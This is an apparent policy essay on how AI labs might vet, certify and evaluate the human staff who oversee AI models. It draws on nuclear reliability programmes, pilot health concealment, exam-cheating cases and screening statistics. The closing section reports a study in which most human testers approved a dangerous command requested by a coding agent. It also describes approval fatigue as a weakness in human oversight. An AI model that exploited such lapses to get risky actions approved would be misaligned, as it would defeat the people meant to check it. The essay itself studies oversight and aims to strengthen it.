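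The manual states that removal is not a punishment or a basis for discipline. But after the decertifications at Malmstrom, crews had reason to see it as punishment. If an employer uses the same procedure for illness and misconduct, people who are ill will expect others to suspect them of misconduct.

### The Energy Department's version

The Department of Energy runs a closely related scheme, the Human Reliability Program, for people who work with nuclear weapons and weapons material at its own sites. It created the programme in 2004 by merging two older ones, and the rules are in federal regulations. A supervisor, medical staff, a management official and the department's security staff each review every participant once a year. A psychologist interviews participants annually and gives them a written psychological test every third year. Participants also take at least one unannounced drug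 test and one alcohol test every 12 months.

The two schemes screen for much the same things but treat a person under suspicion differently. Under the Energy Department's regulations, temporary removal is a precaution and not in itself a reason to cut pay or benefits. A participant who loses certification can ask for a hearing before an officer outside her own management. In the military, appeal rights depend on the service. According to ClearanceJobs, the Army and Navy allow a written rebuttal and the Navy also allows an appeal, while the Air Force only lets people ask a higher authority to reconsider.

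Private contractors run most of the Energy Department's nuclear sites, and their civilian employees can resign, join a union or go to court. The department's scheme is therefore the better model for an AI company, at least on procedure.

### How the programme became a paperwork exercise

In 2014 two reviews of the nuclear forces, one of them the Welch–Harvey review, found that the reliability programmes had become too complex and burdensome. GAO later described how this had happened. Inspectors came about every 18 months and went through hundreds of personnel and medical files to check whether the commander and the medical staff had made the right decision about each person. They could fault a commander for certifying someone who had just had a routine eye check-up, even if that person had then done her job without trouble. They also cited units for trivial matters, such as filling in a form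 in the wrong colour ink. One person's mistake could lead to an unsatisfactory rating for a whole wing or submarine.

Commanders protected themselves by adding procedures that the rules did not require. Some units suspended people for every off-base medical appointment, whether or not it had any bearing on their reliability. Inspections gave commanders the same kind of perverse incentive that exams gave missileers, because inspectors graded the commanders' files and commanders therefore focused on keeping those files in order.

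The Defense Department rewrote the rules between 2015 and 2017. It reduced the programme to nine essential elements, including a clearance, a medical evaluation, an interview with the commander and continuous monitoring by peers and supervisors. Commanders no longer had to decertify someone temporarily as soon as they received information that might disqualify that person. Inspections went from every 18 months to every 24, and inspectors began to ask staff how they would handle a given situation first and open files only afterwards.

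The Air Force also set up a central office to do the first review of many people moving into nuclear posts. Previously, the commander of the unit they were leaving did this review. Many of these commanders had no nuclear experience, and officials told GAO that the commanders had applied the standards too strictly or too loosely and had often finished late.

A 2016 review suggests that the old system had excluded far too many people. Early that year the Air Force re-examined the cases of 3,167 security staff it had previously decertified or disqualified, and found that 2,628 of them, or 83 per cent, could be eligible again. Some had recovered from an illness. Others had been excluded for reasons the programme had since dropped, such as poor performance after hypnosis. The Air Force was short of security staff and had an interest in finding them eligible, so the figure may overstate how many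 were fit. Even so, many had probably been fit for the work for years before anyone looked at their cases again.

The evidence that the reforms made people more open is weaker. Officials at one wing told GAO that their staff now felt more comfortable disclosing mistakes to inspectors, but this is a secondhand account from a single wing. The Air Force had not yet measured the effect of its changes to the scheme for security staff.

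### People who hide illness to keep a licence

A missileer who expects to be suspended for seeing a doctor has a reason to avoid doctors. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in pilots, who cannot fly without a medical certificate. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues these certificates and asks applicants to list their recent visits to health professionals.

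Hoffman and colleagues (2022), in *Healthcare Avoidance in Aircraft Pilots Due to Concern for Aeromedical Certificate Loss*, surveyed 3,765 American pilots. About 56 per cent said they had at some time avoided health care because they feared losing their medical certificate. About 46 per cent had sought medical advice informally, and 27 per cent had withheld or misstated something on a health questionnaire. The pilots were volunteers, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. The questions covered a whole career and all kinds of health problems, so the survey doesn't show how many pilots were unfit to fly on a given day.

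*Airplane Pilot Mental Health and Suicidal Thoughts* (2016), by Wu, Donnelly-McLay and colleagues, reports the results of an anonymous web survey in which 233 of 1,848 airline pilots (12.6 per cent) reached the threshold for depression on a standard questionnaire. Among those who had worked as an airline pilot in the previous seven days, the share was 13.5 per cent. Seventy-five pilots reported suicidal thoughts within the previous two weeks.

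*Importance of Anonymity to Encourage Honest Reporting in Mental Health Screening After Combat Deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) compares what American soldiers said anonymously with what they told their employer, the Army, a comparison that neither survey makes. In 2008 an Army brigade back from deployment went through its routine health screening, which recorded each soldier's name with the answers. Of these soldiers, 1,712 then took an anonymous survey. Soldiers reported depression, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts two to four times as often when they were anonymous. A named questionnaire would therefore have missed at least half of the soldiers who were willing to admit to these problems anonymously.

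How much an employer asks also seems to matter. Some American states ask doctors applying for a licence about any past mental illness, while others ask only about conditions that impair them now. Dyrbye, West and colleagues (2017) found in *Medical Licensure Questions and Physician Reluctance to Seek Care for Mental Health Conditions* that 40 per cent of 5,829 doctors would be reluctant to seek treatment because of concerns about their licence. The odds of reluctance were about a fifth higher in states with the broader questions. The difference is modest, and the states may differ in other ways, but it suggests that narrower questions reduce doctors' reluctance a little without removing it.

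The worst known consequence came in March 2015, when a co-pilot for the German airline Germanwings locked his captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. He had seen several doctors about his mental state in the preceding months, but neither he nor they told the aviation authorities. The French accident investigators concluded that he probably feared losing his right to fly, and noted that he had no insurance against the loss of income. German rules also gave doctors no clear guidance on when danger to the public outweighed a patient's confidentiality.

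Regulators have tried several remedies. In 2010 the FAA began letting pilots fly while taking any of four common antidepressants, at first only after 12 months of stable treatment. For six months it also offered not to penalise pilots who admitted they had hidden such treatment. Since 2021 European airlines have had to give their pilots access to a support programme in which trained colleagues help them before a problem ends their career. In 2024 an FAA advisory committee made 24 recommendations, including a way for pilots to disclose past conditions without punishment. American airlines, unions and the FAA have also run a joint programme since the 1970s that has treated pilots for alcohol dependence, monitored them and returned thousands to the cockpit.

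These measures have not ended concealment. In 2023 the Washington Post reported that the FAA was investigating nearly 5,000 pilots, all military veterans, who were receiving disability benefits for conditions they might not have declared on their medical forms. The FAA had closed about half the cases and ordered about 60 pilots to stop flying immediately. So most of these pilots had apparently risked their careers to hide something the FAA did not consider an immediate danger.

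### What a screen can and cannot find

Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff in sensitive posts, one of whom will do deliberate harm. Its screening test catches 90 per cent of such people and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. These figures are invented, and the accuracy rates are optimistic.

The screen will flag about 50 of the 999 harmless people, since 5 per cent of 999 is 49.95, and has a 90 per cent chance of flagging the dangerous one. The lab will therefore have a list of about 51 people, at most one of whom is dangerous. The probability that a flagged person is dangerous is 0.9 in 50.85, or under 2 per cent. For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall from one in 20 to about one in 1,100.

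America's National Research Council made the same point about polygraphs in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). In its example, an agency tests 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies, and sets the test to catch eight of the ten. About 1,600 people fail, and nearly all of them are innocent.

Screening looks even less useful for a single team. It would flag about two reviewers on a desk of 40, but at the same base rate there is only a 4 per cent chance that anyone on the desk is dangerous.

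A second, independent check would help. If the lab put its 51 people through another screen of equal quality, three or four would still be flagged, each with roughly a one in four chance of being a real threat. But checks on the same person are seldom independent. Someone with foreign relatives and large debts may fail both for the same harmless reasons, and someone with a well-prepared false identity may pass both. Each extra check also gives a dangerous person another chance to pass.

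Screening still has some value. Checking an applicant's identity produces few false alarms, and a careful background check may deter some people from applying. A flag can also justify a closer look, as long as the lab doesn't treat it as a verdict.

Screening works better on common problems. Suppose a screen with the same accuracy were used for depression, at the 12.6 per cent rate from the airline pilots' survey. In 1,000 people it would flag 113 of the 126 who were depressed and 44 who were not, so 72 per cent of the flags would be right. If half of those with depression hid it, as the soldiers' study suggests they might, the screen would flag only 57 of them and miss 69, and 56 per cent of the flags would be right. How an employer treats people who disclose a problem therefore affects how well its screen works, and for illness it may matter more than the choice of questionnaire.

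### Vetting at AI companies

AI companies disclose little about how they vet staff, and most of what they disclose concerns spies and thieves. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that Anthropic told the Financial Times it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. In a filing before its stock market listing in November, the company wrote that people had sought jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try. It also warned that foreign governments and competitors might pressure staff after they joined. Anthropic's privacy notice for staff and applicants lists background checks among the information the company collects, but doesn't specify how thorough the checks are.

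OpenAI reportedly introduced stricter vetting in 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft*, 2025). The company has since found a more alarming reason for vetting, a recording device in an executive conference room, which it disclosed in October 2026. Former employees were not surprised, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), because some staff had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT launched.

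Anthropic and OpenAI are recruiting people to watch for insider threats. Huxiu's article *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), citing the labour-data firm Revelio Labs, reports that such hiring rose from 14 posts in 2025 to 33 in 2026 at Anthropic, and from nine to 22 at OpenAI.

These checks protect model weights and trade secrets, which a lab needs to do. They don't establish whether someone is fit to read alerts at four in the morning, because an exhausted reviewer with a clean background will pass all of them.

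The federal government has offered to help with the security side. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June, directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days, by early October. The partnerships are meant to protect advanced AI from theft. Agencies may help in several ways, including "assisting with personnel vetting," but they don't have to offer vetting help and companies don't have to accept it.

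Government involvement poses the greatest risk to foreign staff, though they may also benefit from it the most. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 had been born or educated abroad. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, even inside the United States. Anthropic suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, but it could impose similar controls on another model, and overseers who lost access to that model would suddenly lose the main tool for their job.

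The problem is worst for people who test dangerous capabilities. Their tests may deliberately draw out weapons information, and showing it to a foreign colleague can legally count as exporting it to her country. Licensing policy for military technical data rules out Chinese nationals altogether. An article in Just Security predicts that labs would have to keep some employees away from certain weapons tests, though not from the models in general. It argues for vetting people on their contacts and conduct, never on nationality alone, with more thorough checks for those whose access could allow more harm. Labs would lose fewer good testers this way than under a ban on foreigners, and would probably catch more spies, since a foreign government can also recruit citizens.

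Privacy law complicates deeper checks. Most frontier labs are headquartered in California, where an employer who commissions an outside background investigation must tell the person being investigated, get their written permission and let them request a copy of the report. A witness from a group that works against economic espionage told the Senate that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company would not want to show a candidate its assessment of whether they are a spy. A Just Security article suggests that the government could keep the sensitive material and send the lab only a recommendation, or that Congress could override California's procedures for a few defined posts.

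Either change would make it harder for a person to answer the case against her. That matters more for overseers than for other staff, because someone may want them removed for reasons unrelated to security. The government is not neutral, because the same memorandum directs agencies to adopt the most advanced models without delay. An overseer who holds up a release may therefore inconvenience the government, which is both a customer for the model and the body that vets her.

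Federal employment law would stop a lab from copying the military's health checks. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer cannot ask about an applicant's health before making a job offer. It can ask current employees about their health only if the question relates to the job and the business needs the answer. Regulators accept narrowly designed medical examinations for police officers and firefighters because public safety depends on their work. A lab could make a similar argument for a few of its overseers, but not for everyone with a security badge. Another federal law bars most private employers from screening staff with lie detectors.

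### Choices for anyone designing a programme

The military's distinction between access and technical knowledge translates fairly well into a question about AI work: what could this person do alone? Just Security proposes light checks for most employees, a closer look at people who query unreleased models or run weapons and cyber tests, and rigorous scrutiny for those who could move model weights or disable safeguards. A lab could adapt those levels to its oversight posts along these lines:

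| Post | Harm one person could do alone | Checks that fit the post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer of flagged activity | Close a real alert, or misuse customers' data | Identity, work history, conflicts of interest |
| Tester of weapons or cyber risks | Misreport a result, or take dangerous output home | The same, plus foreign contacts and outside financial ties |
| Engineer who can switch off monitoring | Blind the company to what its models are doing | The same in more depth, repeated at intervals |
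| Member of a release committee | Argue for release because of a personal stake | Shareholdings, bonuses and other interests in the outcome |

Changing a post is often easier than investigating the person who holds it. If two people must agree before anyone can switch off a monitor, the lab no longer depends on finding the one dangerous employee in 1,000. The nuclear forces do both. Under the Department of the Air Force manual, a person can sometimes start work on an interim certification before her clearance is complete, but commanders may not pair her with someone who also has only an interim certification.

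When a lab asks about health, the research on doctors favours questions about whether someone can do the work now, rather than about her medical history. Her manager rarely needs to know the diagnosis. In the military, when a victim of sexual assault chooses to report confidentially, medical staff can tell the commander to suspend her from nuclear duty without giving the reason. A lab could use a similar procedure for everyone. An outside clinician would tell the duty manager that a reviewer was fit, unfit until a certain date, or fit with limits such as no night shifts.

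Labs should not adopt any version of the military's requirement that PRP candidates have "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty", because it would screen out useful sceptics.

The hardest choice is probably who decides. Commanders run the PRP because they see their people every day, and the reforms after 2014 strengthened their authority. In a lab the equivalent would be the overseer's line manager, who may also be under pressure to ship the product. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October for a "breach of trust" after they had accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. The company may have had good grounds, but when an employer judges the trustworthiness of its own critics, neither outsiders nor colleagues who are wondering whether to speak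 up can easily tell a security decision from a reprisal.

A workable compromise would let a manager suspend an overseer immediately for a few days, but require someone outside the product business to confirm any longer removal. The overseer would get written reasons by a fixed date, as missileers do, and a hearing like the Energy Department's. If she had recently opposed a release, the case would go to the independent board committee that the White House accord requires. This process would be slower and would sometimes keep a bad employee in the job for longer, though she would have no access to anything sensitive while the case was pending.

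A person who stands down also needs an easy way to return to duty. The case of the security staff whom the Air Force found eligible again in 2016 suggests that people can wait a long time if nobody has to reopen their cases. A lab should set a review date for every suspension and let local staff end the suspension. It should not cut the person's pay or bonus, and it should use the same neutral status for illness, bereavement and conflicts of interest so that colleagues cannot infer the reason. Suspected misconduct should go through a separate procedure with a different name.

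A review desk also needs enough spare people to cover for a reviewer who is unfit for duty. At Malmstrom, the remaining crews had to work their decertified colleagues' shifts. A reviewer who knows that her friends will have to work her shifts may come to work when she shouldn't.

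## Testing whether overseers are competent

The demand for perfect scores at Malmstrom was unreasonable even for excellent officers. A missileer who knew 97 per cent of the material would pass a 30-question test about 99 times in 100, but she would get a perfect score only 40 per cent of the time. Her chance of three perfect scores in a month would be about 6 per cent, so on average she would have a perfect month less than once a year.

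An officer who gets three questions in 100 wrong would have to cut that to about one in 850 to have a 90 per cent chance of a perfect month. Few people could do that by studying. But she misses an average of only 0.9 questions per paper, so one text message will usually give her the help she needs. When commanders demand perfection, she can very easily meet the standard by cheating and has nearly no hope of meeting it honestly.

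A year of scores could still show which officers knew more. An officer who knew 97 per cent of the material would answer 1,080 questions over the year, and her average would nearly always fall between 96 and 98 per cent, so a colleague who knew 99 per cent would reliably rank above her. But with checklists and a partner, both could probably do the job equally well.

### What the Air Force changed after 2014

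Lieutenant General Wilson wanted to test missileers the way the Air Force tests aircrews, a system he described at the March 2014 briefing, which the Department of Defense transcribed. Aircrews have a "boldface" list of a few emergency actions they must remember however bad the situation. They also receive a master question file on the important points of operating their aircraft, and take a test on it every quarter. Every 17 months they have a full evaluation, which typically includes an open-book test, a closed-book test, an emergency in a simulator and an observed mission. Missileers would have the same system, with an observed shift instead of an observed mission.

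The Air Force carried out most of this, though not all of it:

| Change announced or proposed | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Monthly tests marked pass or fail, with no score | Adopted in early 2014; written exams were still pass or fail in 2024 |
| Extra simulator sessions in place of monthly tests | Adopted by early 2015; since replaced by a minimum number of hours |
| Boldface list | Adopted |
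| Published question file | The 2023 rules provide for a secure question bank instead |
| Full evaluation every 17 months | Adopted, at 18 months |
| Observed shift in a launch centre | Not among the required parts of the evaluation in the 2023 rules |

Accounts of the monthly tests differ slightly. Lowther wrote in February 2015 that an extra simulator session had replaced them. That June, Major General Weinstein told Congress that missileers still took one closed-book test a month, on boldface (House Armed Services Committee, *Update on Findings and Recommendations*, 2016). The monthly tests probably no longer included the long papers, only a short check on the essentials. Weinstein also said that missileers had previously taken 47 tests a year, each of which counted as a certification. Under the new system, they had two simulator sessions a month and chose the content of one, so that they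 could work on whatever they found hard.

Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the missiles and bombers, set out the later rules in *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT) Crew Standardization and Evaluation* (2024). A missileer must requalify within 18 months and can do so at any point in the last six. She answers 20 open-book questions from a bank of 100 and must get at least 17 (85 per cent) right. She must get every boldface item right, but she can explain the actions in her own words or demonstrate them in the simulator. She and a partner then work through a simulated shift with at least seven types of event. In critical areas, such as nuclear safety, the examiners can only grade her qualified or unqualified, and one unqualified grade fails her. In other areas they can record a weak performance without failing her, and no fixed number of weak grades means failure.

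Several of the rules deal with problems that investigators found at Malmstrom. Each wing must keep at least two simulator scripts in use and retire each one after six months. Squadron examiners should not evaluate people they have mainly taught. After the simulated shift, the crew reviews its own performance. If crew members mention a mistake that the examiners missed, the examiners are not allowed to count it, so the crew can discuss its errors frankly without lowering its grade.

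Air Force Global Strike Command's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT) Crew Training and Certification* (2025) sets separate rules for practice. In December 2025, missileers had to spend at least 16 hours in the simulator each quarter, up from the 12 hours that had replaced the two monthly sessions in 2023. They also attend at least two classroom sessions a quarter. After each one, they take an open-book check and go over their wrong answers with the instructor. The results are kept without names, as a measure of how well the teaching worked.

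There is little evidence on whether the reforms reduced cheating. Lowther interviewed more than 50 people at the missile bases a year after the scandal and found that crews could now practise without fearing that a mistake would take them off duty. But he had helped to investigate the old system, and a year of new money and attention from generals might have improved morale regardless of any changes to the tests. According to the House committee's record, courts-martial in the missile force fell from 4.9 per 1,000 airmen in 2011 to 2.2 in 2014. Those figures cover all offences by everyone in the force, including guards and mechanics, and the fall began two years before the reforms. None of the witnesses offered a measure of whether crews still shared answers.

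The secure bank also has a weakness. It holds only 100 questions, so a group of missileers could collect most of them. If they copied out every 20-question paper they saw, each drawn at random from the bank, five papers would expose about 67 of the questions on average, and ten would expose about 89.

### Cheating in the Navy and at Three Mile Island

The cheating case at the Navy's nuclear training unit in Charleston was nearly as large as the one at Malmstrom. It involved 76 enlisted sailors, according to the House Armed Services Committee. The Associated Press reported in August 2014 that they had been sharing answers to the instructors' qualifying exam for at least seven years, and that the Navy was expelling at least 34 of them.

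Vice Admiral Terry Benedict, who ran the Navy's submarine missile programme, told the committee that this was a "very small cloistered group" and not a systemic problem. He credited the Navy's culture of integrity, because another instructor had reported the cheating, which nobody at Malmstrom had done. But 76 people is not a very small group, and the first effective report took seven years, so that culture was hardly a strong safeguard. Benedict also said that Admiral John Richardson, the head of the Navy's reactor programme, had consulted experts on cheating and examined how sailors moved from exhausting duty at sea to teaching ashore. Richardson then took steps to stop that move from pushing people to cheat.

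The Three Mile Island cheating case was much smaller. One of the two reactors at this Pennsylvania power station partly melted down in 1979, and the other stayed shut while regulators decided whether its owner was fit to restart it. In April 1981 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) examined the station's operators for their licences. Its staff later noticed that two shift supervisors had given nearly identical answers. The NRC made the operators sit new exams, and a law professor, Gary Milhollin, held hearings on what had happened. He found lax supervision in the exam room and also cheating on the company's weekly quizzes.

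In 1982 a licensing board set conditions for the restart. Outside auditors would examine the company's training and testing for two years. Training managers would have to make surprise visits to classes and exams, and the company would have to routinely check samples of answers for signs of copying. Unlike most of what the Air Force did in 2014, these measures were mainly meant to catch cheats.

| | Malmstrom | Charleston | Three Mile Island |
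| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exam | Monthly proficiency tests | Qualification as an instructor | Operator's licence |
| Benefit of a good result | A higher rank among colleagues | A step towards promotion | Permission to run the reactor |
| People involved | 100 implicated | 76 | Two on the federal exam, others on company quizzes |
| How answers spread | Mostly by text message | Between candidates, over several years | Between people in the same room |
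| How it came to light | A drug investigation | A report by another instructor | Similar answers on two papers |

Ranking cannot fully explain the cheating. The reactor operators needed a licence and the sailors a qualification, and neither group gained much by scoring far above the pass mark. Cheating doesn't require reused questions either, since the two supervisors at Three Mile Island could copy from each other on an exam with new questions. All three exams had serious consequences for the people who took them, but so do many exams on which few people cheat. We also know of these cases only because someone found the cheating, so we cannot tell from them how often high stakes lead to it.

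The comparison suggests that each factor contributes differently. High stakes give people who fear failing a motive to cheat. Ranking extends that motive to people who would have passed comfortably, and they were most of the cheats at Malmstrom. Reusing questions affects the scale of cheating, because an answer is worth passing on only to someone who has yet to face the same question. The two exams where answers could circulate in advance had the most cheats. An organisation that stops ranking people but keeps reusing questions will therefore still have a problem with cheating among its weakest candidates, whom it most needs to identify.

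### Choices for a lab

A lab that wants to test its overseers has to decide how much of their work has right answers. There are right answers about when to escalate an alert, how to halt a model, and how to preserve evidence after an incident. A written test works well for the escalation rules. Halting a model and preserving evidence are better tested in a drill, because someone who can describe how to halt a model may still fumble when the usual control doesn't respond. The hardest part of the job is deciding whether an ambiguous case is serious, and neither a written test of rules nor a drill measures that well.

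Boldface is the easiest idea to borrow. A lab could list about ten things that an overseer must be able to do at four in the morning without looking anything up, such as halting a run and reaching the person on call. It should publish the list, because a published list can't be leaked and the purpose of the test is to get staff to drill the list until they know it by heart.

For the longer rules test, the number of questions matters more than the pass mark. On the missileers' current paper, someone who knows only 80 per cent of the material has a 41 per cent chance of getting the 17 out of 20 needed to pass, or 65 per cent if allowed a second paper. Raising the pass mark to 19 would cut the chance on one paper to 7 per cent, but it would also fail 12 per cent of people who know 97 per cent of the material. With 40 questions and a pass mark of 34, the weaker candidate's chance falls to 29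 per cent and the stronger one almost never fails. A 29 per cent chance is still too high for a lab to rely on this test alone.

How often a lab should test its overseers depends on how fast their work changes. An eighteen-month interval is far too long for someone whose tools and models change several times a year, but a full exam at every release would bring back the constant testing of the old missile force. The Air Force gets around this by letting its headquarters order a short evaluation on one subject when equipment or war plans change substantially. A lab could similarly hold a full certification once a year and add a brief check when a new model or escalation rule makes old knowledge dangerous.

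The people who write and mark the tests should not be the candidates' teachers or managers. A teacher is tempted to cover what she knows is in the exam, and a manager may pass weak candidates to fill the rota. The Air Force recommends one examiner for every seven missileers, which would mean about six for a review desk of 40. A senior examiner also watches each new examiner conduct an evaluation, and fails any who wrongly pass or fail a crew. A small lab without enough people to separate these roles could share examiners with another company, if both can protect their secrets.

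AI can help to write questions, but it is less reliable at marking answers that call for judgement. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compared AI and human reviewers of research proposals with a human panel. When choosing the better of two proposals, one AI judge agreed with the panel 80.5 per cent of the time, close to the 83.1 per cent for individual human reviewers. But it identified the panel's best proposal only 55 per cent of the time, against 70 per cent for people, and the worst 60 per cent of the time, against 75. This matters because examiners most need to recognise the candidates who should clearly pass or clearly fail.

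Deciding whether candidates may use AI is harder. MATS, a fellowship programme for AI safety researchers, gave about 394 applicants for its summer 2026 intake a test of research judgement. The test's grading scale, described in MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, included a tier labelled "Cheated" for people who had misused AI tools. A ban makes sense if the aim is to see what applicants can do on their own. But overseers use AI all day, so a test without it would not measure the work they actually do.

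A lab could test candidates on the boldface list and the rules without AI, in a supervised room without phones, and let them use AI for drills and cases. Before using a case, staff should check whether the AI tool can solve it alone. If the tool gets every case right, a candidate can pass by copying its answers. Some cases should therefore include an AI summary that is confidently worded but wrong, so that a candidate passes only if she reads the underlying log. These cases would also test for automation bias.

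Practice has to be kept separate from testing in the records as well as on the timetable. At Malmstrom it was not, and crews stopped looking for their own weaknesses. A lab's managers may promise to ignore practice results, but someone choosing between two candidates for promotion will be tempted to look at them. Removing the names, as the Air Force now requires for classroom checks, is safer. On a desk of five people, though, it is easy to guess whose results they are even without names, so the lab should not keep individual practice results at all.

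### When experts disagree about the answer

Much of an overseer's work has no answer key. The best recent evidence on how to test such judgement comes from a related task, choosing between proposals for AI safety research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) published 92 pairs of proposals, each labelled with the one an experienced researcher preferred. They estimated that other experienced researchers would agree with the label 77 per cent of the time.

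Reaching even that level took a lot of work. The team recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. An AI model wrote 135 proposals, and four researchers scored each one from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To check whether a preference was more than one person's opinion, the team compared it with the scores of the two researchers who had not been in that discussion.

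Agreement was 53 per cent before the discussions, barely better than chance, and 49 per cent afterwards across all the judgements. It was 68 per cent when the researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, but these judgements were fewer than a fifth of the total. The team then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which raised the estimate to 77 per cent. A stricter comparison, using only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gave 83 per cent but covered just 50 of the 92 pairs.

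The 77 per cent agreement was on cases chosen because one option looked clearly better, so it would be lower on an ordinary mix of cases. Some of the disagreement was about substance, such as whether a technique would work, but some arose because a researcher had misread the text. Time may have been a factor. The schedule in *TASTE* gave researchers six minutes to read each proposal and four to discuss it, and a commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that this was too little for a considered opinion. A release committee should have more time than that, though a reviewer with a queue of alerts may not.

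Baig and colleagues found that AI models did worse than people. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60 per cent of the time, and most of the others were close to chance. Some models changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when the order of the two proposals was reversed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models at the time on general tests of agents. With only 92 pairs, a model's score can be off by about ten points either way, so the study does not reliably show which model is best. But it suggests that a lab should not rely on a model alone to decide whether an overseer's judgement is good.

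These results make it hard to set a pass mark for a short test. Suppose a lab builds a test of 20 cases, each with two possible answers, and experts agree with the answer key 77 per cent of the time. If the lab sets the pass mark at 90 per cent, as the Air Force did for missileers, only 13 per cent of experts will pass. If it lowers the mark to 65 per cent, 93 per cent of experts will pass, but so will 13 per cent of people who guess by tossing a coin. Adding more cases mostly solves this problem. With 60 cases and the same 65 per cent mark, about 99 per cent of experts and only about 1 per cent of coin-tossers will pass. At ten minutes a case, the longer test takes ten hours, which is too long for one sitting but manageable over a year.

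A lab can also improve its answer key by using old cases whose outcome is now known. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a test of judgement in long tasks, bases its answers on what happened after each decision. When human reviewers learned the outcome, 170 of their 172 clear preferences matched those answers. But hindsight makes a decision look easier than it was. In one category of questions, AI judges that saw only the two options agreed with each other 51.7 per cent of the time. An overseer who closed an alert may have decided well on the evidence she had, even if the alert later proved real. Before such a case goes into an exam, a few experts who don't know the outcome should try it, using only the information available at the time. If they can't get it right, the case should be used for training instead.

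Agreement with experts can also be the wrong thing to reward. An overseer who sees a danger that everyone else has missed would lose marks for it, and a lab that selected for agreement would gradually end up with reviewers who think alike. Examiners should read the reasons behind any answer that differs from the key and be free to accept it. They should also let candidates say how sure they are. In the TASTE study, confidence after discussion helped to distinguish judgements that other experts shared from those they did not. A reviewer who knows when she is unsure can also ask for a second opinion.

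### A sample certification

The table shows how a lab might combine these choices for someone who reviews flagged activity. The numbers are starting points, and a lab should adjust them once it knows how its own experts perform.

| Part | Task | Conditions | Standard | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Must-know actions | Explain or demonstrate about ten actions from a published list | No notes or AI | All correct, in any wording | Every quarter |
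| Rules | Answer 40 questions on escalation, evidence and reporting | Handbook allowed, no AI, supervised | 34 correct | Once a year, with a short supplement after major changes |
| Drill | Handle a simulated incident with a partner | Normal tools, including AI | No failure on a critical step; examiners judge the rest | Once a year |
| Judgement | Decide 60 cases, giving reasons and a level of confidence | Normal tools; some AI summaries are wrong | 39 answers that match the key or that examiners accept | Five cases a month |

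The whole programme would take each reviewer about two working days a year. The experts would together spend more time than that. If four of them each spend ten minutes on every case, 60 cases take 40 hours in total, plus the time needed to find or write the cases.

Five cases a month could easily turn into another monthly test. To prevent this, the lab would issue no monthly marks and decide the result only at the end of the year. All the reviewers on a desk would answer the month's cases before anyone discussed them, so there would be no answers to pass on. They would then argue about the cases in pairs, as the researchers in the TASTE study did, but only their original answers would count. Afterwards the cases would go into an open library for practice and never appear in an exam again. A new reviewer would work through her 60 cases during training and make no decisions alone until she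 had passed.

The lab would record each part of a reviewer's test as "passed" or "not yet". Her manager would see only the overall result, because a manager who knew that one reviewer got 58 cases right and another got 44 would eventually use the difference to decide a promotion. The examiners would keep the details and tell the reviewer which kinds of case she got wrong. If she failed a part, she would stay on full pay and work with a certified partner while she prepared for a new version of it.

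This design would not suit a release committee. The committee's few members make too few decisions for a pass mark to mean much, and some of them may outrank any examiner the lab could appoint. The lab could still test them on the rules they apply and have them work through a past release decision with the names removed. A better way to test their judgement would be to have each member write down, before the committee meets, what she expects to go wrong and how likely it is, and to compare these forecasts with events a year later.

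## Measuring how well overseers work on the job

An exam shows what a reviewer can do when she knows she is being tested. On an ordinary shift, she may have seen nothing but harmless alerts for a week, and the software may already have suggested an answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of people in such conditions. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks with an AI agent that kept asking permission to run commands. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it.

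The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They were not trained overseers, and nothing of their own was at risk. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automated check that blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Even so, many of the people who approved the command would probably have recognised it as dangerous in an exam.

### Why capable reviewers miss things

Repetition was part of the problem. The testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after answering 50 or more requests. Ordinary users of the agent refuse about 3 per cent of all permission requests, nearly all of which are presumably harmless. If the testers refused harmless requests about as often, they were hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a safe one late in a session.

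Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through repeated prompts without looking at them closely. People are more careful with some kinds of request. When the agent presents a whole plan for approval, Anthropic's users reject it 39 per cent of the time.

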